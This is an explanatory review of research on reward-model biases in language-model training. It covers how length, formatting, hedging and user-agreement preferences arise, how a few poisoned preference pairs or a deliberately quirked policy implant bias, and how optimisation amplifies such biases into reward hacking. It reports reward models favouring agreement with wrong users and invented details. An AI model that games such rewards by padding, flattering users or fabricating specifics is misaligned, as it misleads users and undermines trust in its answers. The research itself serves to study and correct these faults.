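Most prompts in this benchmark come with one good answer and three bad ones, so about 75% of all answers are labelled "rejected". The 82% rejection rate for long answers in the Focus subset is only modestly higher. The odds ratio is large because short answers were rejected much less often, at a rate of about 42%, calculated from the odds ratio and the 82% figure. The 47% for answers with section headers is nearly double the 25% expected by chance.

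A reward model trained on data like the Focus subset would thus learn to give lower scores to long, heavily formatted answers, and one trained on data like the Factuality subset might learn to reward headers. The known reward-model biases favour long answers and lists, but those answers lose in the Focus and Ties subsets, so the length and formatting results are not a rediscovery of those biases, as Ravuru and Srivastava present them. A reward model with the usual biases would tend to prefer the wrong answers in these subsets.

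It is also debatable whether refusal phrases are spurious in a safety test. When someone asks for private information about another person, refusing is often the right answer, and it is hard to refuse without using a refusal phrase. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where words such as "terrible" predict a negative label because they are part of what makes a review negative. Apologies are a better candidate for a spurious feature, since a model can refuse without apologising.

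These figures are weak evidence about reward models. RewardBench2 is a benchmark, not a training set, and the researchers ran only the part of their method that finds correlations, without testing a reward model. A model may not rely on a correlation in its training data. In their own experiments on text classifiers, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10 in a dataset of logical inferences, but neither of the two classifiers they trained on that dataset relied on the pattern.

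### How few biased pairs it takes

Zhang and colleagues changed the training pairs and measured the effect on the reward model. They took UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted every sample that contained bold text or lists. Then they added a small number of pairs in which an answer with the formatting beat the same answer without it. After training, they tested each reward model on 200 pairs per format, in which the two answers differed only in that format. An unbiased reward model would score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

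| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The base dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is no more than about 100 pairs. That was enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists.

The linear formula for the weight on a spurious feature helps explain why so few pairs suffice. Suppose a share p of the pairs differ only in having a list, by one unit, and the version with the list always wins. No other pair differs in lists at all. The mean difference μ_ℓ is then p, the spread v_ℓ is also p, and lists have no link to quality, so c is zero. The weight on lists becomes

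$$\theta_\ell = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_\ell}{v_\ell} = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{p} = \frac{2}{\beta}$$

The share cancels out, so it affects only how quickly the weight approaches its end point. A hundred pairs move the weight towards the same value as a thousand, because nothing else in the data pushes it the other way. (At β = 1, a weight of 2 is outside the range where the formula is accurate. Under the exact logistic loss, the weight on a feature that is always preferred keeps growing as long as training continues, but the number of pairs still affects only how fast it grows.) Zhang and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, which fits the steady rise in the table.

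This is strong causal evidence that a small bias in the pairs can produce a large one in the reward model, but the conditions were close to the most favourable for producing it. In ordinary data, answers with lists differ from their rivals in many other ways and sometimes lose, so a hundred pairs that happened to favour lists, among 70,000, would bias the reward model much less.

The top row of the table shows a reward model whose training pairs contained no bold text. It still scored the bold version higher in 57.5% of 200 test pairs. That is only just distinguishable from chance, but if the preference is real, it must have come from something other than the formatting of the training pairs.

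### The language model underneath

One possible source is the language model that the reward model was built from. The reward model starts training on preference data with whatever that language model already associates with a good answer.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured these biases by having a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This finds the highest-scoring one-token answer without relying on sampling. They then sorted words using a dictionary from psychology that separates agency (individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills") from communion (relationships, with words like "love" and "friends").

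They compared ten leading public reward models, some based on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, using 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, which rules out the explanation that some words get high scores whatever the question. Even the Llama-based models, though, had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

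Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. After training on 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the two was still there. It was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

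With 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more. The source of the pairs made little difference. The 100,000 figure applies only to one pair of base models and one kind of value. Reward models based on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between them and either of the others. A striking gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may well preserve the base model's leanings too.

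Of all the evidence about sources, this comes nearest to a controlled experiment on realistic data. The researchers changed the base model, held the preference data fixed, and got a different reward model. They can't say which property of the base model is responsible, since Llama and Gemma differ in size and design as well as in training text. But the same split between agency and communion words appears in the probabilities the two models assign to words before any instruction training, which points to pretraining. The gap may persist partly because of the training method, low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a model through a small set of added parameters and limits how much it can change.

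Neither "freedom" nor "love" is the better one-word answer to an unanswerable question, and few preference pairs bear on the choice, so the reward model keeps its base model's leanings. The same could happen with any feature that the pairs leave undecided, including formatting. When Christian and colleagues directly compared the word probabilities of a Llama and a Gemma chat model, "Freedom" was the token that most set Llama apart. For Gemma, the Markdown marker for bold text came first and "Love" came second. Their training experiments followed value words and not formatting, so it is still a guess whether a reward model inherits a preference for bold text in the same way.

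### The policy that writes the candidates

Developers often have the policy write the answers that annotators compare. If the policy's better answers share some quirk, annotators who care only about quality will still choose answers with the quirk.

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy like this on purpose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with a mixture of good answers that mentioned "AI" and worse ones that didn't. They then collected preference data in the usual way. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and each prompt's best and worst answers became a preference pair.

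In 41.2% of the pairs, only the winning answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the losing one did. A survey of human annotators showed a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%. However, when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Across all of these pairs, the version with "AI" scored 0.61 points higher on average.

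To check that the link with quality was responsible, Hahm and colleagues trained two more policies. The first policy's answers were only slightly better when they mentioned AI, and the second's were about equally good either way. With the slight advantage, the quirk still appeared in the pairs and the reward model, and taking the best of 16 answers raised the share that mentioned AI from 11.0% to 33.2%. With no advantage, the share didn't rise.

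The share of answers mentioning AI can rise even if the reward model is unbiased, because any judge that picks this policy's good answers will also pick its answers about AI. Four outside reward models also raised the share, even though they all scored the version without "AI" higher when the content was matched. To separate the two effects, the researchers used the biased pairs to train reward models for two other policies, in which the word had no link to quality. During reinforcement learning, the share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The biased pairs alone can therefore pass on the quirk, but the share reached 100% in the original policy, where the quirk also accompanied quality.

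Hahm and colleagues also diluted the biased pairs with ordinary ones from HH-RLHF. The quirk still appeared at about full strength when biased pairs made up 5% of the data, though this is far more than the 0.14% that Zhang and colleagues needed for lists. The two experiments measured different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a difference in this direction makes sense because Zhang's pairs differed only in formatting. Hahm's winning answers were also better, so the reward model could fit those preferences partly by scoring quality.

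The experiments show that the mechanism works when someone builds a policy to set it off. Hahm and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether ordinary training produces such policies. The policy wouldn't need a hidden trigger, since a version that mixed the two kinds of answer on all prompts spread the quirk just as readily. It would only need a habit that appears more often in its good answers than in its bad ones, and most language models probably have a few such habits.

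## What current reward models over-reward and under-reward

Researchers can use counterfactual pairs to test any finished reward model for quirks, even if its developers never released the training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five public reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training procedure but start from different language models, one from Llama and two from Qwen. The fourth is a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, from 2023, is based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model.

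| Reward model | Concise right answer beats wrong one | Verbose right answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Agreement with a user who is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
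| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

### Length

Maths problems are useful for testing whether length affects a reward model's scores, because a solution can be made longer without becoming less correct. Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt each question in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, 100 times. For each question they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then rewrote the correct solutions to be wordier, averaging 477 words. If length had no effect, the wordier version would outscore the incorrect solution as often as the original correct one did.

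The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when both answers were short, but it picked the right answer 84% of the time when that answer was padded. A program that always chose the longer answer would also do well on this test. The four newer models became less accurate when the right answer was padded. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points, so on at least a quarter of the questions, padding stopped it from scoring the right answer above a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove length bias. The three Skywork models fit that explanation, since they all penalise padding, though by 7.5 to 13.9 points depending on the base model.

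The triplet doesn't include a verbose wrong answer, and an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padding, perhaps clumsily, so some of the penalty may be for bad prose rather than length. Other results in the same paper support this. When the reward models scored 64 ordinary solutions to the same maths question, the correlation between length and score was within 0.03 of zero for each of the four newer models and 0.30 for DeBERTa.

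On RewardBench2, by contrast, all five models' scores rose with length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.61). But that calculation pools answers to different prompts. If some prompts call for long answers and also get high scores, the correlation rises, but a policy can't exploit this because its answers are compared only with other answers to the same prompt.

Shinoda and colleagues split a benchmark by whether the better answer was also the longer one. FsfairX, a Llama-based reward model, was right 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, scored about 90% and 89%, so the second subset isn't simply harder. Yet both models did badly on RM-Bench, which deliberately varies style. When the worse answer had the more elaborate style, FsfairX was right 50% of the time and GRM 46%. Even a 70-billion-parameter reward model with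 almost no length gap on the first benchmark was right only 52% of the time on these pairs.

### When a preference for length or structure is an error

None of this shows that a reward model should ignore length, and Fein and colleagues don't ask for that. Their standard is that verbosity alone shouldn't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. That is hard to dispute, but it covers only questions with checkable answers.

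The best argument for rewarding length is that it partly reflects how much information an answer contains. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate length from information by having GPT-4 write several versions of its answers and then judge them against the originals. Extra words helped only when they added something to the answer. Detailed answers beat the originals, which beat concise ones, but answers lost when they were repeated three times in a row or padded with broad, unrelated details.

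This experiment used GPT-4 as the judge, so a conventional reward model may behave differently. Asking for detail can also improve an answer in ways other than adding information. "Information" here means conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the text is to predict from the prompt, so an invented fact can count as information just as a true one can. Hu and colleagues also show a case in which GPT-4 chose a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive while people chose a shorter one.

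Even people who build length corrections are unsure what the corrections should aim for. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often favour thorough explanations and sometimes ask for them. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that longer is always better, but propose an adaptive correction instead of a uniform one. Fein and colleagues report seeing existing corrections go too far and hurt performance. The newer models' results on padded maths look like the same problem.

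The case for structure is similar, and its effect has been measured directly on a reward model. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used language models to rewrite responses with and without various kinds of formatting, then scored both versions with the Llama-based Skywork reward model. Adding a list changed the score by an average of 0.02 across a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero, but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. That increase seems justified, because numbered steps are useful in a how-to guide. Bold text raised the score by 0.39 on the broad mixture and 1.04 on how-to guides, which is harder to justify. On the broad mixture, emojis lowered the score by 2.20 and exclamation marks lowered it by 1.02, so the model under-rewards a cheerful tone if some users like one.

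A feature can be useful for some prompts and spurious for others, so an average over all prompts can hide both over-rewarding and under-rewarding.

### Hedging and stated confidence

To test hedging, Fein and colleagues compared answers stated flatly with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that direct right answers should score highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers.

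On average across four sets of questions, every model preferred the direct wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. The Llama-based Skywork model did so for more than 99% of the maths questions. The only exception in any single set was AllenAI's model, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a collection of factual questions with believable wrong options.

Reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct. The drop was largest in maths, where the Llama-based Skywork model picked the hedged right answer only 27% of the time. This is a serious fault in a model that developers use to train language models to express uncertainty honestly.

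Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, and the researchers' proposed order allows for it. They attached the same phrase to every answer, so it gave no information about how reliable any particular answer was, and most readers would prefer a right answer without it. But the reward model penalised hedging almost as often when it couldn't identify the right answer. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, the Llama-based Skywork model scored the right answer higher without the hedge 99.7% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, and 98.6% when it hadn't.

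The models did somewhat better with an explicit label. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and recorded which label scored highest. If a reward model's scores reflected its ability to answer the question, it would favour "high" on questions it got right and "low" on the others. The rank correlation between the favoured label and whether the model got the question right was 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model, 0.27 for AllenAI's model, and zero for DeBERTa.

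### Agreement with the user

The sycophancy test adds a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. It uses only questions that the reward model answered correctly without the suggestion, because deferring to the user may be sensible when the model doesn't have the right answer.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it between 24% and 63% of the time. The rate varied widely by subject, with AllenAI's model switching on 76% of the maths questions but only 27% of those in PlausibleQA.

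When the user suggests the correct answer, agreement should be 100%, since the reward model already had the right answer and the user has just confirmed it. AllenAI's model agreed with correct users 99.6% of the time, so its 58% agreement with wrong users is clearly deference. The Llama-based Skywork model agreed with correct users only 89% of the time, and sycophancy can't explain the other 11%. Part of its 31% agreement with wrong users may therefore be general instability when the prompt changes. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt would have measured that instability.

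### Answer order and model style

The order of options in a prompt can influence a reward model, as when someone asks whether to take the train, the bus or the car. This is different from favouring whichever response comes first, which a reward model can't do because it scores one response at a time. Fein and colleagues listed the possible answers in a sentence and moved the right one from first place to last.

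Position bias varied by model and task, so a single figure would describe it poorly. DeBERTa's accuracy on maths was 37 points higher when the right answer came last, whereas the newer models tended to favour the first option. For the Llama-based Skywork model, the gap was 24 points in maths, about 2 points on MMLU, and zero on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

The last feature is resemblance to the writing of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable 4,800 chatbot responses to real users' prompts were to each of ten language models. A response resembles a model's style if it is more predictable to that model than to the typical member of the other nine. They correlated this resemblance with the reward.

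The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. The largest was 0.37. All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model released in 2024. They don't seem to give especially high scores to text in the style of their own base models. The smallest Skywork model's scores had a correlation of −0.05 with its base model's style.

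This is the weakest of the five findings because quality was not controlled for. Text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B may simply be better on average. A difference in quality could also explain why the Skywork models gave lower scores to text that resembled Llama 2, an older model.

### Biases along one direction

Fein and colleagues divide these biases into low-complexity and high-complexity classes. Before a reward model scores a response, it represents the response as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used these to find a direction for each bias. For hedging, for example, they subtracted the average activations of direct answers from those of hedged answers. They call a bias low-complexity if removing such a direction from the activations largely corrects the scores. They put length, hedging and answer order in this class, although answer order needed a few directions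 in the multiple-choice test. They put agreement with the user and model style in the high-complexity class.

The second check was to train a simple classifier to separate two kinds of response from their activations, remove the direction it relied on, and train it again. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random response of one kind above a random response of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

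| Feature | Before removal, range over five models | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer order | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with right or wrong users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The numbers support the division less well than the paper suggests. Model style behaves much like answer order, since both are moderately easy to detect at first and close to undetectable after one removal. The last row, unlike the others, compares agreement with a user who is right to agreement with a user who is wrong, and the activations hardly distinguish the two. Agreement itself may be quite simple to represent, but it is hard to correct because the harmful kind looks almost the same as the helpful kind, so an edit that reduces one also reduces the other.

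The division is even weaker evidence of where a bias came from. Fein and colleagues describe the low-complexity biases as arising from spurious correlations, but a direction shows only how the finished model stores a feature. A language model could represent length in an easily readable form before it is trained on any preference pairs. If removing the direction changes the scores, the reward depends on it, but that dependence could have come from annotators' tastes, an accidental correlation, the base model, or a developer's overcorrection.

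The high-complexity biases could also come from correlations. Fein and colleagues suggest this, saying that these biases may be hard to remove because the features are correlated with quality and with one another. Lamparth and colleagues point out that preference data alone can't always show which features are spurious. Finding a feature's direction doesn't show whether the feature is spurious either.

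### Searching for quirks nobody suspected

All of these tests start from a feature that researchers chose to check. Wang and colleagues automated the search for features. A language model reads responses with their scores and proposes features that might raise the reward. Other models write counterfactual pairs for each proposed feature. The reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model that stands in for human judgment, then evaluate the pairs. The search keeps features that the reward model favours and Claude doesn't, generates variations on them, and repeats.

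On the Llama-based Skywork model, the search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten held up on prompts the search hadn't used, with three different models doing the rewriting. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers to political questions. The search reached it by accident, after a typo in one sampled response led to proposals about spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spacing.

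A more worrying candidate bias appeared when users asked about events that never happened. Answers scored higher if they included a quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues then had the rewriters add specific, plausible, invented details about the event. This raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but Claude preferred the embellished version only 16% of the time.

Other entries on the list are debatable, such as suggesting that a user distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. This counts as a bias because Claude preferred answers without it, but many people would consider it reasonable advice.

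*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain why one response outscored another. A second model checks each explanation by adding the supposed cause to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both checks become the preferred examples in the explainer's training.

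Applied to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, another public reward model, the method turned up six suspicious patterns:

- padding that repeats the same content
- more formal or technical wording, much like the jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested
- restating details from the user's own message
- mentioning related matters that the user hadn't asked about
- more assertive wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect"
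- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty, such as "roughly 80–90% confidence"

The last of these seems to contradict the penalty for hedging, but a percentage sounds expert to a reader, even if someone made it up, while "I'm not entirely sure" sounds ignorant. The two results also come from different reward models.

He and colleagues kept a pattern only if it passed both edits and came from a pair where the reward model disagreed with the human label. This filter is sensible but loose, because a disagreement about a whole pair doesn't show that this feature caused it. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both edits, compared with the 25% that would pass if each edit moved the score up or down at random.

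The edits also sometimes change more than the intended feature. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriter was supposed to add a reference to the source of the information. It changed the answer "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems", and the reward model's score rose by 1.2 points. But the edit also corrected the singular to the plural, so it is unclear which change raised the score.

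Even if a reward model's quirk passes every check, a policy may never learn it. Wang and colleagues say this of their own findings, since some of the rewarded text is very unlike anything a reference policy would write. Triple spacing is an obvious example, whereas confident wording and invented detail are already common in chatbots' answers.

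## How optimisation turns a small bias into a dominant trait

Most of the biases researchers have measured in reward models change the reward by a point or two, and some by much less. Even the smaller biases can come to dominate a policy's answers if the KL penalty is weak.

### How a bonus multiplies the odds

The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also applies to a feature that many answers share. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's answers have some feature. The judge gives those answers a bonus of δ and otherwise scores both groups alike. The new share p′ then satisfies

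$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\delta/\beta}$$

If 10% of answers have the feature before optimisation, the odds are 1 to 9. With a bonus of 0.5 and β = 0.5, optimisation multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and the share rises to 23%. With the same judge, the share rises to 58% at β = 0.2 and to 94% at β = 0.1.

The calculation assumes that answers with and without the feature are equally good, meaning that their scores have the same distribution once you subtract the bonus. If answers with the feature are half a point worse on average, with the same spread, the difference cancels the bonus and their share stays at 10%. If they are half a point better, their share at β = 0.5 is 45% instead of 23%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a more general version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious feature. The distortion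 then depends on how the spurious part varies among equally acceptable answers. The calculation also assumes that the bonus is the same for every answer with the feature and that training reaches its ideal end point, which real runs may not do.

Best-of-n amplifies a feature by selection. If 10% of a model's answers have the feature and a judge always ranks those answers first, best-of-16 returns an answer without it only when all 16 draws lack it, which has a probability of 0.9^16, or 18.5%. The feature therefore appears in 81.5% of returned answers, the highest share any judge can produce with 16 draws. A judge that also scores quality will produce a lower share. If quality scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the feature adds 0.5, best-of-16 raises the share from 10% to only about 20%, close to what the KL formula gives at β = 0.5.

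Hahm and colleagues got a result between these extremes with their policy whose better answers tended to mention "AI". Best-of-16 raised the share of answers mentioning it from 20% to 60%. If the share had started at 20% for every prompt, a judge that always ranked those answers first would have raised it to 97%.

### What happened to length and lists

Two studies from 2023 measured amplification in policies trained in the ordinary way. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning on 7-billion-parameter Llama models with three sets of preference data: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, with human labels), Stack (technical answers, labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogue, with synthetic labels). Answers got longer in all three. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, the researchers sorted answers into groups 20 tokens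 wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group, where any gain had to come from something other than length.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

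The 2% figure for WebGPT is unreliable because few of the length groups contained answers from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, the answers averaged 120 tokens, which allowed a fairer comparison. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of it. The Stack policy's answers were near the length limit from the start, so it had less to gain by writing more.

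The last column comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward only for approaching a target length. The resulting policy's win rates over the starting model were about the same as those of policies trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models, which may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%.

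So rewarding length seems to have improved the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty caused this. Repetitive padding is unlikely under the reference policy, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to the reference may do best by adding description. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack. The experiment is better evidence that policies learned little from these reward models beyond length than that they learned nothing useful.

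*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested whether averaging several reward models would prevent this kind of exploitation. The researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out preference data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time.

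Averaging reward models improved results on a summarisation task. Answers selected by a single reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an average of five models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with an average of five that were pretrained separately.

The ensemble did not correct errors that all its reward models shared. On a dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and the share was similar for preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists, whether it was trained against the ensemble or against any of three of its five members. Counting lists in the preference data would not have predicted this increase. If the policy started near 8%, its odds of writing a list rose by a factor of 11.5, which takes a reward bonus of only 2.4 times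 β.

On the summarisation task, outputs doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the judge scored factual consistency instead, the summaries got shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contain errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's members disagree usefully near their training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction further away.

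Newer models still do this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges to compare two stories and pick the better one. In one run, the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters. When a larger reference judge rated that policy highest, 94% of its stories opened with the same line.

Some biases don't grow during optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy for 600 steps against a Llama-based Skywork reward model. The policy's stated confidence stayed at its starting level until they added a length penalty, even though Fein and colleagues had found that a reward model of this kind strongly penalised hedging. One possible reason is that few of the policy's answers were hedged at the start. If 97% of answers already have a feature, even a large bonus can't make it much more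 common.

### Why quality rises and then falls

A policy that writes many lists may still be better than the one it replaced. To find out when optimisation stops helping, Gao and colleagues needed far more quality ratings than people could supply, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' outputs with the gold model.

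The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b), and the gain returns to zero at d = a/b. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so policies could be optimised further against them before quality fell. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

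Later work extends these curves in two ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement-learning curve to direct preference optimization and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. And Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that the gain in true reward can't exceed

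$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Ten times as much data raises the useful K by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew with the square root of log M, though for the smallest reward model plain log M fitted almost equally well. Their theory treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw, so it can't represent a judge that favours lists in general. It therefore explains why gains run out, but not why a bias shared across responses would reverse them.

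The exponential formula itself gives a condition for reversal. For a single prompt, differentiating the average true quality q with respect to 1/β, the strength of optimisation, gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(q, r)$$

Quality rises as long as better answers tend to score higher among the answers the policy currently writes. It peaks when the covariance between quality and score falls to zero.

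Suppose the reward is true quality plus a bonus for a feature independent of quality. The covariance of reward and quality is then the variance of quality, which is never negative. The policy may write lists 94% of the time, and its answers will be exactly as good as if it had learned from an unbiased judge at the same β. However, going from 10% to 94% lists takes a KL divergence of about 2.0, slightly more than best-of-16 uses in total. Quality therefore improves less when the KL budget or the number of draws is fixed.

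Gao and colleagues describe a similar case, where the judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of any gain in score is real, and quality never falls. Quality did fall in their experiments, so this kind of noise can't be the only cause. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike anything in the judge's training data. For example, a judge trained on answers of 100 to 300 words may learn that longer is better and apply the rule to answers of 2,000 words. Among those, the longer ones are worse, so the covariance turns negative.

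A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore also an unreliable guide to how good a policy it will train. Raychev and colleagues saved a judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the final version, which had 82.3%. They measured accuracy on human-written stories, but during policy training the judge scored stories the policies had written.

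When a feature is correlated with quality, optimisation can increase both. In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, the policy's win rate rose along with its mentions of "AI" under best-of-n and both training methods. A developer who tracked only the win rate would have missed the increase in mentions.

### When a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are extreme enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the judge's score into true quality and an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, where large values become exponentially rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where large values become rare more slowly.

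To see why the difference matters, suppose a policy moves a small share of its probability, 1/t, onto responses whose error exceeds t. That raises its average score by about one point or more, whatever t is. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1/t}{P(\text{error}>t)}$$

If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, the penalty is about 0.05 at t = 100 and 0.0009 at t = 10,000. The policy can gain its extra point with almost no penalty by giving an absurdly overrated answer once in 10,000 times, even if its other answers don't improve. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, the penalty is 0.95 at t = 100 and approaches 1 as t grows. It then discourages the policy from exploiting rare errors, since it is about as large as the reward they add.

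Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence from the starting policy and no gain in true quality, though training won't necessarily find them. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence improves true quality without bound.

Real reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B, a public reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and found that they were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. However, they tested only two reward models, and light-tailed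 scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

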